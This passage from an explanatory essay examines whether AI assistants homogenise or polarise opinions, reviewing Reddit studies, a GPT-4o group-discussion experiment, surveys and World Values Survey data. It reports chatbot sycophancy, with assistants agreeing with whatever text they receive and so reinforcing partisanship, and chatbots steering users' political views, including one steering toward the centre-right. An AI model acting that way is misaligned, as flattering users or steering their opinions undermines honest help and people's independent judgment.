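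Political comments on Reddit moved in the opposite direction. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment by how often it used phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier.

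Liberal commenters' comments became more liberal and conservative commenters' comments more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. The change was largest among people who rarely commented, whose writing also shifted most toward a style typical of AI.

Wang and colleagues think sycophancy explains this. Replies that looked machine-written leaned towards the opinion in the post they answered. This made people more partisan when they replied to their own side and more moderate when they replied to the other, and the first effect was stronger. The request included the post being answered, so the assistant may have been agreeing with the post rather than with its user. An assistant that agrees with whatever text it receives can push two groups apart if people mostly reply to those who already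 agree with them.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Wang and colleagues counted the 30 percent of comments that looked most machine-written as AI-assisted, but this cutoff was a convention, not an estimate of how many people used ChatGPT. They also stress that their results concern what people posted, not what they believed. The data end in March 2023, so they describe an early chatbot and its first users.

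Online communities also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared monthly posts in 26 information-seeking communities and 90 hobby communities, then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Post counts in the two groups had already been diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect on such posts. Their largest estimate, an 18 percent fall in posts to communities for idle curiosity, matched the earlier trend.

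Their study counts posts and does not measure opinions, but the same problem of a trend that began earlier could affect any before-and-after comparison. For instance, the variance in scientific abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues checked for this by testing several false release dates, and found no similar polarization. They did not compare the forum with a similar one over the same months, so another event that winter could still explain part of the shift.

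### Who talks to whom

Communities can also become more or less alike when people change groups, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two people hold an opinion of 0.2 and two hold 0.8. The variance of the four opinions is 0.09 however they are grouped. If each person is paired with someone who agrees, all of that variance is between the pairs, and if each pair contains one person from each side, all of it is within the pairs.

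Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, tested whether AI affects this kind of sorting. In 60 online sessions with 557 people in total, small groups discussed a controversial political topic for three minutes at a time. After each of four rounds, people could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In the rest, GPT-4o suggested messages they could send with one click.

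The suggestions came in two versions. Individual assistance helped people express their own position, while relational assistance also took account of what others in the group thought and aimed at mutual understanding. Huq and colleagues measured sorting using assortativity, a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when people share groups with those who agree with them.

| | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
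|---|---|---|
| Sorting by opinion | No clear difference from unaided groups | Fell by 0.135 |
| Distance between groups' opinions | Grew more than in unaided groups | No clear difference from unaided groups |
| Messages from the AI | 45% | 37% |
| Effect on the conversation | Many more messages | Somewhat more messages, with a warmer tone |

Only 6.4 percent of participants changed their stance, so these effects came almost entirely from people choosing different groups. About a third switched groups after each round in every condition, but the groups they joined differed between conditions. Huq and colleagues attribute the mixing under relational assistance to the tone of the conversation. People who sent many friendly messages tended to end up in groups with more varied opinions. Even the messages people wrote themselves became friendlier when they had relational assistance.

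The evidence that individual assistance divides people is less consistent. Such assistance increased the distance between groups but not the main measure of sorting, possibly because most people gathered in one large group while a few drifted away. A small group with unusual opinions can raise the average distance between groups without changing who most people are grouped with.

The experiment is more informative about online communities, which people can join and leave easily, than about villages, churches and families, which are much harder to leave. It also lets people move, which they never do on the grid in Axelrod's model. An assistant that helped people with different views keep talking would not change their opinions at first, but it would give them more chances to influence each other later.

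### What surveys can show so far

A direct test would track the opinions of several communities as their members began to use assistants. No survey or panel study appears to have linked assistant use to opinions converging across communities or countries. Existing surveys mostly cover who uses AI and for what.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults were using chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different. These figures limit how many people assistants can have influenced directly, but they do not show whether anyone's opinions changed.

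Comparing users with non-users would not show whether AI makes opinions more alike, because the two groups differed beforehand. The economist Nicholas Bloom reports that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans in the United States used AI at least weekly in late 2025. The difference disappeared after controls for education, industry and occupation. If users held more similar opinions than non-users, the reason might be that more of them had been to university or worked in offices.

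Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes how John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested the way popular chatbots steer conversations about policy and society. He used answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey of Americans. All of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts, although Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right.

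If people followed these nudges, the result might resemble the example where everyone moves 20 percent of the way to the middle. Both parts of the variance would shrink, and a study that reported only each part's share of the total could miss the change. But the analysis describes which way chatbots push people and does not track whether their opinions shift in response.

The study proposed in *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* would come closer to a test. The proposal argues that assistants could moderate people's views by encouraging them to deliberate, or could repeat those views back to them, and that nobody has adequately tested either possibility over a politically meaningful period. The study would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months. Some would use a chatbot however they liked, and others would use one instructed to present balanced perspectives.

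An average shift to the left or right would not show whether communities had converged, since they could all shift together. The researchers would also have to report the variance between groups, such as supporters of different parties or members of different religions, and the variance within them. With so few participants, they could do this only for large groups and fairly large changes.

A rough calculation suggests how much erosion surveys could detect. If half the members of the two communities with averages of 0.3 and 0.7 use an assistant that moves them 20 percent of the way to 0.5, the gap between the averages falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Researchers who surveyed a fresh sample of 1,000 people from each community before and after would probably notice this fall, because chance would typically change the measured gap by only about 0.009. They could easily miss slow erosion if the gap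 fell by only about that much between surveys.

If users moved only 2 percent of the way, the gap would shrink by 0.004. Researchers would then need to survey about 20,000 people from each community each time for the change to be twice the typical error. Interviewing the same people both times would reduce this number. Researchers should therefore be able to detect large, rapid erosion with ordinary surveys, but a slow drift could continue for years before anyone could measure it.

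### Values during decades of global media

Films, television and the internet also carried similar messages to many countries, and surveys cover several decades of their spread. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the World Values Survey, in which 406,185 people in 76 countries answered the same 40 questions about values between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were.

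Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The average change was small, but some values diverged a great deal, especially those about tolerance and personal freedom. The standard deviation of the country averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141 percent, so the variance between countries became almost six times as large.

Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Much of the overall divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world.

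Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. So the growing differences between countries were not just a by-product of people disagreeing more everywhere.

Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. The link between being close together and having similar values roughly doubled in strength over the period, although similar wealth remained a better predictor. Whether values converged depends on which communities one compares. This pattern resembles Axelrod's model, in which neighbours come to agree while distant groups stay different. But neighbouring countries also trade with each other and share religions and political history, which could produce the same pattern without people copying each other.

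These results count against the idea that shared media are enough to make values converge. But they don't rule out that foreign media slowed the divergence, because Jackson and Medvedev did not measure how much foreign media people consumed. Wealth, migration and political change may also have made countries' values diverge, and some governments may have deliberately encouraged distinct national values.

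Media were also less uniform than one assistant would be. Some countries banned or regulated Western programmes, and audiences often preferred national or regional ones. People who did watch foreign programmes did not clearly adopt foreign values. Jackson and Medvedev contrast this with education, since another study found that more educated people around the world were culturally closer to Americans. An assistant that explains homework and corrects essays may be more like a teacher than a television channel. If so, the history of broadcasting could understate its influence.

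Unlike television, an assistant also answers in the user's own language and helps to write what the user says to others. And even if country averages stayed distinct, they would not show whether the regions, religions or classes within each country were becoming more alike.

The survey is still useful as a baseline because its data end around the time ChatGPT appeared. The divergence had already slowed by then. In the 33 countries with data from all three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. If the next surveys find that countries are converging, assistants will be only one possible explanation. The case for their influence would be stronger if values converged faster among communities that had adopted the same assistant than among otherwise similar communities that had not.
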